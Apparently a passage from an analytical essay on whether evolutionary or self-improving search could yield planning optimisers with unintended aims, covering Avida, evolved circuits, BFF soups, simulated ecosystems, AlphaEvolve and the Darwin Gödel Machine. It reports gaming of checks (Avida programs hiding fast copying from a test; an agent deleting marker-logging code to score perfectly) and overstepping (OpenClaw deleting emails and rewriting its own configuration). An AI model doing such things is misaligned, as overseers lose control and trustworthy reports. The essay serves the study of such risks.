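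The case that looks most like scheming comes from Avida. Ofria wanted to stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying sped up anyway. The test environment supplied different inputs from the main one, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the test inputs.

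The programs needed no plan to do this, though a human who behaved the same way would be practising deception. A simple rule, "with these inputs, don't copy", was enough, and selection favoured it because Ofria deleted the programs that lacked it. Exploitation on its own is therefore poor evidence of an inner optimiser. It does support the premise that selection tests only behaviour. It also shows that a search can get past a filter without containing anything that understands the filter, which is directly relevant to how well people could control a larger search.

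The collection can't show how common exploitation is. Lehman and colleagues chose the most striking stories people sent in, and nobody counted the searches that produced what the experimenter wanted. But they call such surprises routine, and the stories come from more than 50 researchers working on very different problems, so exploitation isn't rare.

### Circuits that used stray physics

A simulated creature can exploit only what the simulator contains. Physical hardware gives evolution more to exploit, as Adrian Thompson found in 1996 when he evolved a circuit on a real chip that software could rewire. He wanted the circuit to tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz one, and he gave it 100 of the chip's cells but no clock, which engineers normally use to keep the parts of a digital circuit in step. He evolved a population of 50 candidates for about 5,000 generations, testing each candidate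 on the chip itself.

The search produced a circuit that distinguished the tones almost perfectly, and nobody could fully explain how. Thompson could switch off many of the 100 cells without effect. Yet the circuit got worse when he disabled certain cells that had no wired connection to its output. These cells presumably influenced the rest of the circuit through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects, which designers of digital circuits normally try to ignore. The circuit also worked less well when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip.

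In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described in *The Evolved Radio and Its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* how they tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal of its own, from a handful of transistors on a board with programmable connections. Some of the successful circuits were radio receivers that generated no signal themselves. They used the circuit board's metal tracks as an aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers, and produced the required output from those signals.

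Both experiments are clear cases of unintended exploitation, though neither circuit is an optimiser. They show that an evolved candidate can acquire a connection to its surroundings that doesn't appear in anyone's description of the experiment. Bird and Layzell hadn't given their circuits a sensor, and a simulation would have contained no radio waves unless someone had thought to include them. The result makes one premise of the argument, that an optimiser gains some means of affecting the outside world, a little easier to believe for searches on physical hardware. However, the circuits only picked up a signal from the room and didn't affect anything in it.

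### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray and Lenski's team both began with a program that could already copy itself. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) asked in *Computational Life* whether self-copying could arise without such a program. Their soup started with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The language, BFF, has ten commands, which move two pointers along the string, add one to a byte or subtract one from it, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, and repeat a passage. The other 246 byte values do nothing when run.

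In each round, or "epoch", the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair into one string of 128 bytes, and ran it for a limited number of steps. Because code and data shared the same string, a program could overwrite itself or its partner. The computer then cut each string in half and returned both halves to the soup. The procedure did not score the programs or reward copying.

The soup of programs was a jumble at first, but in 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took it over within 16,000 epochs. One of them copied itself in reverse, but the copy still worked because the program read the same forwards and backwards.

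The researchers also tested whether the first random soup might already have contained self-copiers by luck. They ran 1,000 fresh soups for only 128 epochs, and self-copiers took over in three of them. When they planted one handwritten self-copier in each soup, it took over in 22% of them in the same period. They also ran soups with no random mutation, and about half still ended up full of self-copiers. They concluded that programs mostly became self-copiers by modifying themselves and each other.

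Two years later, a team that included two of the same researchers revised that conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) developed a test that recognises a single self-copier as soon as it appears, whereas the earlier work could detect self-copiers only once they had taken over. The test let them compare the soup with plain guessing in a slightly different dialect of the language.

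| How the programs arise | Programs tested before the first self-copier, on average |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions that the soup tends to write | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them commands | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 counted among the commands | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps by making it easier to set the two pointers exactly one program apart, so that each byte lands in the right place. Small random mutations also did better than the soup when new bytes came from the best of these mixtures, even if only one byte in 200 changed at a time. With uniformly random bytes, the same mutations did far worse than the soup. Knierim and colleagues conclude that interaction is what allows self-copiers to spread, but that it isn't an especially powerful way to discover them.

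*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that the computer scientist John Koza had already found self-copying programs in another language, Lisp, by random search.

Self-copying is not very difficult in this language. About one random program in 29 million does it, so by Yudkowsky's measure, finding one takes about 25 bits of optimisation, less than a fifth of what Dawkins's sentence needs. Self-copying is also a long way from planning, since a self-copier here is a loop that moves bytes from one place to another. Nobody programmed the self-copying in these experiments, although the researchers set them up in the hope of seeing it.

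How easily self-copying arises depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried a version of Forth in which a single byte can copy itself, and self-copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. They also tried SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction but can express any computation. The shortest self-copier they could write in it was 60 bytes long, or 25 bytes in a variant they designed to make copying easier. Neither version of SUBLEQ produced a self-copier from random code, even after billions of executions. When the researchers planted one, though, its copies often filled the population of programs quickly.

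If all 25 bytes had to be exactly right, the odds of producing them by chance would be about 1 in 2^200. Many other programs would probably also work, so the real odds are better, but evidently still too poor for random search to succeed. SUBLEQ therefore supports the same conclusion as Avida in a more extreme case, because partial steps towards a self-copier have no advantage over random code.

### Worlds of simulated creatures

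Planning seems more likely to evolve in creatures that move about and look for food. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* (Winfield, 2024) reviews one set of experiments in which teams of ten robots pushed tokens to a nest. One robot could move a small token, but large ones needed several robots. Over 300 generations of 1,000 robots, teams of unrelated robots came to concentrate on small tokens, which raised their own scores. Related robots evolved to push the large tokens together, at a cost to themselves. Biologists call such behaviour altruism, but it requires neither planning nor concern for relatives. The robots need only follow a rule, which spreads because their relatives carry it too.

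In *JaxLife*, Lu, Beukman and colleagues (2024) wanted creatures to evolve technology and culture, so they gave them programmable robots to use as tools. The creatures had neural networks with memory, reproduced by making slightly altered copies of themselves, and could reprogram a robot by sending it a message. The researchers proved that these robots could carry out any computation in a world of unlimited size. They also built examples by hand that fertilised land or carried creatures.

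In a run with 128 creatures and 32 robots, the creatures began to travel along diagonal stripes of land and make them more fertile. Robots moved along the same stripes and helped produce food. Later the structure collapsed and energy use fell. Lu and colleagues describe this as rudimentary agriculture and tool use, which is fair if the emphasis is on "rudimentary". The creatures built nothing like the machines the researchers had made by hand.

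Larger populations gave mixed results. No meaningful patterns appeared with 32 creatures, but larger groups produced patterns across the whole map. With 256, the population repeatedly boomed and crashed as it exhausted its main food source, and messages had almost no effect on the creatures' behaviour. Each run lasted 65,536 steps on one graphics processor. The researchers warn that results vary wildly with the starting conditions.

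Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025), a team led from Harvard's Kempner Institute, simulated much larger populations in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*. Their grid worlds had up to 1,024 by 1,024 squares, and populations exceeded 60,000. The creatures had to collect water, energy and "biomass", the material for making offspring. They received no reward signal, and their networks changed only through mutation. Running the largest worlds for two million steps took about ten hours on one H100 chip.

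One of these worlds was a beach, where the creatures at first lived in the water and ate the biomass there. Some wandered onto land, couldn't find their way back, and died, leaving their biomass behind. In a typical run where the creatures had no sense of direction, this went on until nearly all the biomass lay out of reach on land, and the last creature died after about 185,000 steps.

Creatures with a built-in compass did better. After about 150,000 steps in one run, some began to walk inland, eat, and return to the water, which Bejjani and colleagues call mining. By step 200,000 they had cleared the beach. Mining emerged in every beach run with a compass in worlds of 256 by 256 squares or larger. It emerged less reliably in smaller worlds, where populations died out more often. Creatures that could see nearby squares also found food more efficiently, and about 75% of their attacks killed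 another creature.

*What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026), an article from the Kempner Institute, shows one of the largest grids, with 10,000 creatures on it. In the article, the project's leader, Aaron Walsman, says that a large population is less likely to die out from an early accident, so useful behaviour has time to establish itself. This suggests that one cause of failure in small simulations is bad luck, which more computation can fix.

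The miners are very unlikely to be inner optimisers. Their networks are small, with 10,000 to 25,000 parameters, and have no memory. A creature reacts to what its sensors detect at that moment and can't keep a plan from one step to the next. Judging by the results on other maps, the miners also seem to follow a simple rule. Mining emerged in all four runs on an island but in only two of four around a lake. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that this is because walking straight east or west always leads back to water on an island, while no equally simple rule works around a lake. The miners are therefore more like the bacterium that keeps swimming while things improve than the crow with its stick and stone.

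JaxLife's creatures have memory, so a planner could in principle evolve there. But nobody has shown that one did, and a fixed habit of following the stripes would explain the behaviour just as well. Neither experiment had a score for creatures to exploit, and the researchers supplied the ability to reproduce in both. Both produced new behaviour, but no unintended self-copying and no good evidence of planning.

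### Has artificial evolution stalled, or has it barely begun?

Ray hoped that Tierra would lead to something like the Cambrian explosion, when most of the main groups of animals appeared. More than thirty years later, no digital ecosystem has come close. They usually produce a burst of novelty, then variations on what already exists. Tierra's self-copying programs evolved into parasites and hyper-parasites, but never into anything resembling a nervous system. Sceptics take this as evidence that evolution on computers lacks some ingredient, and that running it for longer would only produce more of the same. Ecoffet and colleagues, who take open-ended search seriously, admit that a search that keeps innovating might sound quixotic to most machine learning researchers.

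A few systems have avoided the pattern by some measures. Lu and colleagues describe Geb, the first simulation to pass a statistical test for continuing evolutionary activity, as relatively simple. A system can therefore keep producing novelties without producing anything very capable.

Part of the explanation may be that many digital ecosystems favour simple programs. Tierra's programs became shorter. In an older system called Coreworld, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe, copiers only two instructions long often took over. When its makers introduced a more complex copier, copying errors eventually drove it to extinction. Life on Earth also began with simple copiers, but its surroundings offered new ways to survive to organisms that became more complex. A soup containing only other short programs offers far fewer of these opportunities.

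The reply to the sceptics is that nobody has tried evolution on a large scale. If each of the 60,000 creatures in the Kempner world has 25,000 parameters, and each parameter takes two FLOP per step, then running their networks for two million steps takes about 6 × 10^15 FLOP. That is about 25 orders of magnitude below Cotra's anchor of 10^41 FLOP. An H100 at full speed could do this computation in six seconds, but the whole run took ten hours. Part of the difference is due to chips running small networks inefficiently, but it still supports Sempere's objection that counting only the brains leaves out much of the computation.

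Experiments with physical robots are smaller still. Winfield describes a study of backbone evolution in which three swimming robots competed in each of ten generations. The researchers moulded every new tail by hand from gelatine. Even if they had kept only the best robot in each generation, selection could have supplied at most 16 bits of information.

*Applying Wafer-Scale Evolutionary Simulations to Investigate Hypermutator Dynamics in Large Asexual Populations* (Moreno, 2025) describes the largest populations. It used a single computer chip the size of a dinner plate, with 850,000 cores, to simulate up to 1.5 billion individuals at 549 generations per second. This is still far less evolution than happened in nature. Cotra assumes that 10^21 small animals were alive at a time, and a generation of worms probably takes a few weeks. At one generation a month, they would get through about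 10^31 lives in a billion years, and Moreno's chip would need roughly 500 billion years to match that number. The simulated individuals are also extremely simple. They accumulate helpful and harmful mutations but have no bodies, senses or behaviour, so they couldn't evolve into planners however long the simulation ran.

Moreno's preliminary results give a reason not to extrapolate from small experiments. He studied whether a strain that mutates 100 times as fast as normal would drive out the ordinary strain. Earlier work had found that large populations favour the fast mutators. Moreno found that if only a limited number of helpful mutations are available, the ordinary strain regains the advantage once the population becomes very large. Someone who had studied only populations in the thousands would have predicted the opposite.

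The experiments so far have been tiny, but larger ones wouldn't necessarily produce planners. More computation protects a population from dying out by chance and gives rare mutations more opportunities to appear. It doesn't supply missing intermediate steps, and it can't help if the candidates are too small to hold a planner. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about whether enough pressure in a general enough space would find an optimiser, because they have mostly combined low pressure with restricted spaces or with worlds where simple rules do well. All of them also used blind mutation, unlike newer searches in which a language model proposes the changes.

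Walsman's team is preparing to spread its worlds over many chips. He hopes to see behaviour comparable to that of octopuses or birds, and says nobody knows whether that requires an enormous world or just a well-designed one. If such behaviour appears in creatures with memory, researchers could test them for planning using the method from the crow experiments. Unlike the biologists, they could also save a creature that passed, rerun it thousands of times, and examine every number in its brain.

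## Would anyone run such a search when cheaper methods exist?

Each trial in an evolutionary search yields little more than a score, while gradient descent computes how every parameter should change. A common objection is therefore that somebody would have built a capable planner by a more efficient method long before anyone had enough computation to evolve one. This objection is strong against searches that start from nothing, but weaker against a newer kind of evolutionary search in which a language model proposes the changes.

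### One bit for a billion decisions

The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares evolution to running a business when the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner makes millions or billions of decisions over many years and gets one bit of information about all of them. If the business fails, she can't tell whether the cause was the accountant, the location or a new law. She could learn something by observing which choices are more common among the survivors of a great many companies, but this is slow and extremely wasteful.

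Other methods learn more from each trial. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good outcomes. In one simple form, it treats every move in a won game as good and every move in a lost game as bad. Many of those labels are wrong, but gradient descent can use them to adjust each parameter according to how much it contributed to the moves. In a 2017 comparison that the essay cites, an evolutionary method needed 3 to 10 times as many games as methods of this kind, and the gap was larger on harder problems. A system that also learns how its surroundings work can need even fewer trials. One such program, PILCO, can learn to balance a pole on a moving cart in about 10 attempts, while ordinary reinforcement learning may struggle to do it in 10,000. But PILCO needs too much computation to run on problems much harder than this one.

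A 3- to 10-fold penalty wouldn't stop a determined team. The penalty is this small because the result of a game gives little information about any single move, which limits gradient descent too. Gradient descent gets more information from predicting the next word of a text, because every word supplies a correct answer and the method can compute exactly how each parameter contributed to the error. Language models get most of their abilities this way. They also learn from text that people wrote, a record of human thought that wasn't available to natural selection.

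### Why random trials get worse as networks grow

Gradient descent calculates which small change to a network's parameters would improve the score most. This takes about as much computation as running the network three times. A search that uses only scores has to estimate that change. One way, called an evolution strategy, is to try many small random changes to all the parameters, measure how each affects the score, and then move towards the changes that helped.

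In a landscape with very many dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to the steepest one, so each trial reveals very little. If the search averages N trials on a network with d parameters, the angle between its estimate and the steepest direction is given roughly by

cos(angle) = √(N / (N + d))

The formula assumes small changes and exact scores. An angle of 0° would be a perfect estimate, and one of 90° would be useless.

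| Parameters | Angle after 30 trials | Trials needed for 45° |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61° | 100 |
| 25,000 | 88° | 25,000 |
| 3 million | 89.8° | 3 million |
| 7 billion | 89.996° | 7 billion |

The search needs about as many trials as the network has parameters to get even a rough estimate of the gradient. With a trillion parameters, each step would take about 300 billion times as much computation as a step of gradient descent. If a training run as large as Grok 4's used this search on a network of that size, it would need about 10^38 FLOP, only three orders of magnitude below Cotra's evolution anchor.

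*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites an even more pessimistic theoretical analysis from 2019, which found that the effort of searching by changing parameters grows with the square of the number of parameters. Most reinforcement learning tries different actions instead, and the effort this takes grows with the fourth power of the length of the task. Evolution therefore has its best chance on long tasks that give a reward only at the end.

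Earlier researchers had mostly used evolution strategies on networks of at most a few million parameters, often with 10,000 or more trials per step. Qiu and colleagues used one on language models with up to 8 billion parameters, with only 30 trials per step. They trained the models on Countdown, a task that involves combining numbers such as 100, 50, 6 and 3 to reach a target such as 950. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by four of the seven models.

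| Model | Before training | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

The evolution strategy outperformed reinforcement learning on all seven models, even though the researchers tuned reinforcement learning separately for each model and used the same settings for evolution on all of them. In another experiment, which rewarded short answers, the evolution strategy was also less likely to exploit the reward. Qiu and colleagues think this is because it raises the average score of many slightly different models, which is harder to cheat than a single model's score.

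At 89.996°, thirty trials should be far too few, and Qiu and colleagues call their result counterintuitive. A likely explanation is that the formula treats all directions as equally important. A model that already knows language and arithmetic may need to change in only a few ways to get good at Countdown, and random changes in directions that don't affect the score do little harm. Gradient descent had already trained all these models on huge amounts of text, so the experiment is good evidence that evolution can adapt a capable network to a narrow task, but little evidence that it could produce such a network from random settings.

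### Byrnes's case against the comparison with evolution

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made a broader objection in 2021, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can learn and do what people can. Byrnes doubts that any automated search, including gradient descent, will do for AGI what natural selection did for the brain. He defines the comparison by three features:

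- An outer algorithm searches for an inner one.
- The outer algorithm does most of the design, and people can't tell how the result works.
- The inner algorithm is intelligent by itself once the search has finished, just as a person can answer a hard question without first raising several generations of descendants.

Byrnes can imagine AGI with the first feature and either of the others, but he thinks all three together are unlikely. He prefers to compare the genome to training code, evolution to the engineers who write that code, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training run.

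Byrnes first argues from precedent. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they didn't breed flying machines over many generations. People also invented every well-known learning algorithm themselves. He thinks this is because automated search works best for programs that are quick to run and too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognises objects in photographs. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may run for weeks on a supercomputer but rests on fairly simple principles.

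The second argument is that each trial would take too long. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex has more than 100 trillion synapses, so people must learn nearly everything they know after birth. A search that worked the same way would have to let each candidate learn before testing it. Byrnes expects that to take at least weeks or months, and perhaps more than a year. If a project trained 1,000 candidates at once for a month and kept the best one, selection would supply about 10 bits of information a month, or 120 a year. That is fewer than Dawkins's program needed to find a sentence of 28 characters. Byrnes thinks the programmers would examine the failures and fix the design themselves long before such a search made much progress.

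Byrnes also expects an algorithm found by search to run more slowly than a human-designed version of the same algorithm, possibly by orders of magnitude. For example, if a network built to multiply matrices needs something like a computer's memory, a search may find a way to imitate it with matrix multiplications, but this will be far slower than using the memory already on the chip. This is his weakest argument, because networks trained by gradient descent have the same handicap and still beat hand-written programs at many tasks. It also doesn't apply to searches that evolve ordinary program code.

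Byrnes is least sure about the case where the search produces a system that starts out knowing a great deal and can keep learning without the outer algorithm. He gives two reasons to doubt it. The more a system knows at the start, the less it gains from being able to learn, and the developers would be solving the same hard problem twice, once in the outer algorithm and once in the inner one. He thought GPT-3 fitted the description only in part. Later language models fit it better, and the coding agents described below can repair programs they haven't seen before while their parameters stay fixed. This weakens Byrnes's case against gradient descent as the designer, but it doesn't support the case for evolution from scratch, because gradient descent set those parameters.

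Evolution can also play a smaller role, with gradient descent doing most of the learning inside each trial. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes how DeepMind trained a population of 30 agents to play capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake. Each agent learned during games from its own internal rewards for events such as scoring points. After each set of matches, the computer replaced weak agents with copies of strong ones, altering the copies' internal rewards and learning settings. Byrnes wouldn't count this as evolution designing an intelligence, since people wrote the learning algorithm. The example still matters to the argument about aims because selection adjusted the rewards that shaped what each agent pursued.

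### Letting a language model propose the changes

Random mutation breaks most ordinary programs, but a language model trained on code can suggest changes that usually make sense. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this approach to a 2023 system called Evolution through Large Models. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in January 2024, used the approach to find new mathematical constructions. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes FunSearch's successor and compares the two systems.

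| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function of up to 10 or 20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines |
| Proposals from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Testing one candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Can take hours on many chips |
| Gain from a stronger language model | None | Yes |

A user of AlphaEvolve supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the results. The system picks some earlier programs from its database and gives them to a language model, usually with their scores. The model proposes an edit, the computer runs the edited program, and the result goes into the database for later rounds. This is the breeder setting, except that the changes come from a language model trained on a great deal of code instead of from random copying errors.

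Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting on a method from 1969. At Google, it improved data-centre scheduling and sped up training of the language model that AlphaEvolve itself uses.

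The number of proposals falls about a thousandfold, from millions to thousands, although each proposal and each test now takes more computation. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on a single candidate. They also found that better language models gave better results, so part of the reduction comes from training those models.

AlphaEvolve found the matrix method indirectly, by evolving a search algorithm that then found the method. A program that tries possible solutions and keeps those that score well is an optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, so an evolutionary search has now produced inner optimisers that people can inspect. These optimisers are extremely narrow and look only for mathematical objects. They were also intended, since Novikov and colleagues recommend evolving search algorithms for some kinds of problem.

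People still do much of the work in such a search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematical experts using AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led the system to valid solutions. The method also works only where a computer can score the result, which excludes anything that requires experiments by hand.

Even so, such searches are spreading. Google engineer Laurynas Tamulevičius has announced that AlphaEvolve is generally available to the company's cloud customers. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. Many people can therefore run an evolutionary search over general program code, and they have ordinary commercial reasons to do so.

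### Agents that rewrite their own code

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to coding agents, programs that let a language model read, edit and run code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change instead.

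The search starts with one simple agent. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies records of its own performance, proposes an improvement, and edits its own code to produce a new agent. The new agent joins the archive if it still works and can still edit code. Low-scoring agents stay in the archive too, because they may lead to better designs later.

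After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included better editing tools and making several attempts at a problem before choosing a solution. Many of the gains carried over when the researchers replaced the language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, the original agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the evolved one scored 59.5%.

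Eighty candidates is very few, given that Dawkins's program needed at least 387 to find its sentence. Eighty was enough because the language model could read the records of earlier failures and write a whole new tool in one step. The model's parameters never changed, so the search evolved only the code around it. Even so, one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

The tampering happened in a separate experiment. The language model sometimes claimed to have run a tool when it had only written out imaginary results, and Zhang and colleagues used the search to reduce this. Real tool use left special markers in the agent's records, so the check counted any markers in the model's own text as a false claim. The researchers hid the checking code from the agents and told them not to change the markers. One agent still got a perfect score of 2.0 without solving the problem, by removing the code that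 recorded the markers so that the check had nothing to detect. Another agent scored 1.67 without cheating. The researchers report that such cheating was more common when the agents could see the checking code.

Ofria's Avida programs also evolved to get past a test, but only through blind mutation. Here, a model that can understand code made the change, so deliberate evasion is at least possible. The edit doesn't show whether the model intended it. Its comments describe a switch from text markers to a "structured format", which could be an honest attempt to tidy up the records, and the score would have been the same either way.

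Zhang and colleagues ran the search in an isolated environment with time limits and found no sign of malicious behaviour. They also prevented the agents from changing the rules for choosing parents. Later systems have changed parts of this design. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, a 2026 system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself.

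### What is left of the original argument

Guided searches need far less computation than a rerun of evolution. This would hold even if each search had to train its own language model, because the largest known training run used about 14 orders of magnitude less computation than Cotra's evolution anchor. Guided searches also largely avoid the reachability problem, because a language model can write a working search algorithm in one edit.

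However, they do this by starting with much of what evolution was supposed to produce. The search in the original argument starts without a planner, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a model that can already plan and carry out changes to a program. If that model has dangerous aims, they more likely came from gradient descent on human text than from the evolutionary search. Of the two kinds of accident, the one where nobody wanted an optimiser hardly applies. The other still does, because selecting for high scores can favour agents that do something other than what their makers wanted, as happened on a small scale with the missing markers.

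Biologists and artificial-life researchers may still run a search from scratch, because they want to know how behaviour evolves and starting from a trained language model would defeat the purpose. But their budgets are tiny compared with those of AI companies, and they have little reason to use 10^35 FLOP to produce a planner if other people already have one.

The objection that more efficient methods exist also assumes that somebody chooses the method, which nobody has to do in the ecosystem setting. If programs ever copied and altered themselves across the world's computers, those that spread best would become more common, however inefficient selection is as a design method. Such programs could also use gradient descent or language models to produce new versions of themselves. This possibility is speculative, and it can't explain how the first dangerous planner would arise, because it requires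 capable self-copying software to exist already.

### Is open-ended search essential?

Some researchers think AI will need this kind of search no matter how well gradient descent works. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, argue that training on a fixed collection of human data can't produce an endless stream of discoveries, and that high-quality data may soon run out. They say a superhuman system would have to invent ideas, test them and improve on them. They think language models now make this practical, because a model can vary existing ideas and judge which results people would find interesting.

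Hughes and colleagues call a system open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products. The two conditions, on average, are:

- Novelty: for every T after t, there is a later product T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

A television showing random noise fails the first condition, because the observer soon learns everything there is to know about the noise. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated channels, it may stay novel, but it fails the second condition, since the old channels don't help predict the new ones.

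The definition doesn't require mutation or populations. One of Hughes and colleagues' main examples is AlphaGo, which learned Go largely by playing against itself. Their claim, if true, gives AI companies a strong reason to build systems that keep producing surprises, but not to evolve minds from nothing. The claim is partly true by definition, since a system that exceeds what any person can do has to produce things that people didn't foresee. It is less clear that the system has to do so for ever. Another of their examples, an agent called AdA, had 25 billion task variations to learn from, yet its novelty levelled off after about a month of training.

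Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, first posted in 2025, that such agents are unpredictable by design and hard to steer without removing the freedom that makes them creative. The agents' aims can drift as they change, and it may be impossible to reconstruct how a particular behaviour arose. A safety test is then valid only for the version tested.

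Unpredictability follows from the definition of novelty, but harm doesn't, since a system could keep surprising people with new theorems and never hurt anyone. Sheth and colleagues accept that drifting aims can't be derived from novelty and learnability alone, and they rely partly on reports about existing agents. In one, an agent called OpenClaw began deleting a user's emails after it lost an earlier instruction to ask for confirmation, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. In another, OpenClaw set up a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Neither case involved a population or selection, so an agent can drift from its instructions without evolutionary search.

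## Would the evolved optimiser want what its makers selected for?

The optimiser probably would not want exactly what its makers selected for. Selection acts on what candidates do in the situations they meet, and different aims can produce the same behaviour in those situations. How far the optimiser's aims would differ from the intended ones is much less certain. Most of the debate concerns how evolution shaped humans.

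### Sweeteners, contraception and friendly machines

The argument starts from Dai and Yudkowsky's observation that people inherited drives that used to lead to children, but can now use contraception to satisfy those drives without having any. Selection could hardly have favoured an explicit wish to spread one's genes, because nobody knew that genes existed. *Thou Art Godshatter* imagines creatures that, unlike humans, care only about passing on their genes. They would have sex only to reproduce, and would give up sweets as soon as sweets harmed their chances of reproducing. Grandmothers would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves once they became a burden on the family.

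In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply the lesson to AI. Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, summarises their core claim as being that you can infer little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from the fact that selection or training produced it. It would have been very hard to predict that humans would like ice cream, sex with contraception, or sucralose, a sweetener that tastes like sugar but lacks the calories that once made the taste useful.

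The book also argues that training produces wants. A review in Lawfare gives the example of a chess program, which protects its queen because this helps it win, and quotes the book's conclusion: "if [a mind] is being trained to succeed, it is being trained to want." On the book's website, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* concedes that developers can make an AI seem friendly in situations like those it trained on. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this friendliness would last once the AI invents new technology and creates new options. Those options could expose differences between aims that used to look alike, as cutting the wire did in the lamp example.

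*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares offer an analogy instead of a testable theory. That is a fair criticism of their confidence. Human evolution shows that selecting for one thing can produce a mind that wants other things, but a single case can't show how often this happens or how bad the results usually are.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that a powerful search may find a candidate that meets the written criterion but not its makers' unspoken expectations. He is answering a more hopeful reading of the same case, that because evolution has produced a creature with human values at least once, perhaps people could evolve a machine with them too. His warning applies whether the makers want a mind with ordinary human values, a perfectly moral one or a perfectly obedient one. They could avoid the problem by writing a criterion that captures everything they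 care about, but that is the task they hoped evolution would do for them. Bostrom adds that a search resembling natural evolution might create many suffering creatures inside the computer along the way.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis thinks Bostrom exaggerates the difficulty of making an AI behave morally. *Superintelligence 20*, from an online reading group on the book, quotes his argument that any AI able to manipulate people would have to understand their morality, and that getting it to follow what it understands should then be easy. The makers could choose some admirable dead people and tell the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. But understanding a standard doesn't make anyone adopt it. Biologists understand genetic fitness, for example, and still use contraception. Davis's instruction would also have to become the AI's aim, and an evolutionary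 search can't give a candidate an aim directly, only keep candidates that behave as if they had it.

### Did evolution succeed with humans?

Some critics reply that humans do rather well at what evolution selected for. The human population has grown about a thousandfold in the past 9,000 years. If the criterion was reproduction, humans have met it better than almost any other large animal, and many still want children.

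Soares makes two claims in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. The first, which he hopes is uncontroversial, is that people don't literally optimise for genetic fitness and regularly give some of it up for other things. The second, which he admits is more open to argument, is that the future would not be particularly good if an AI valued goodness only in the way humans value fitness. The first claim is clearly right. Parents love adopted children who carry none of their genes, and, as Bostrom points out, most people ignore obvious ways of spreading their genes, such as donating sperm or eggs.

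The very low birth rates that Dai pointed to are hard to explain as a good reproductive strategy, since nearly all children in rich countries survive and could have several children of their own. In a comment published by the economics website Econlib (2010), a reader defends small families, arguing that humans, unlike fish or ants, specialise in a few very valuable children, and that raising a successful child now takes more investment than ever. This could explain why people have three children instead of ten.

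The number of people alive is also the wrong measure, because it mostly reflects how well human drives worked while they still led to children. The worry about an evolved optimiser is what it would do after gaining new options. Humans are only at the start of that period, since reliable contraception has been widespread for about three generations.

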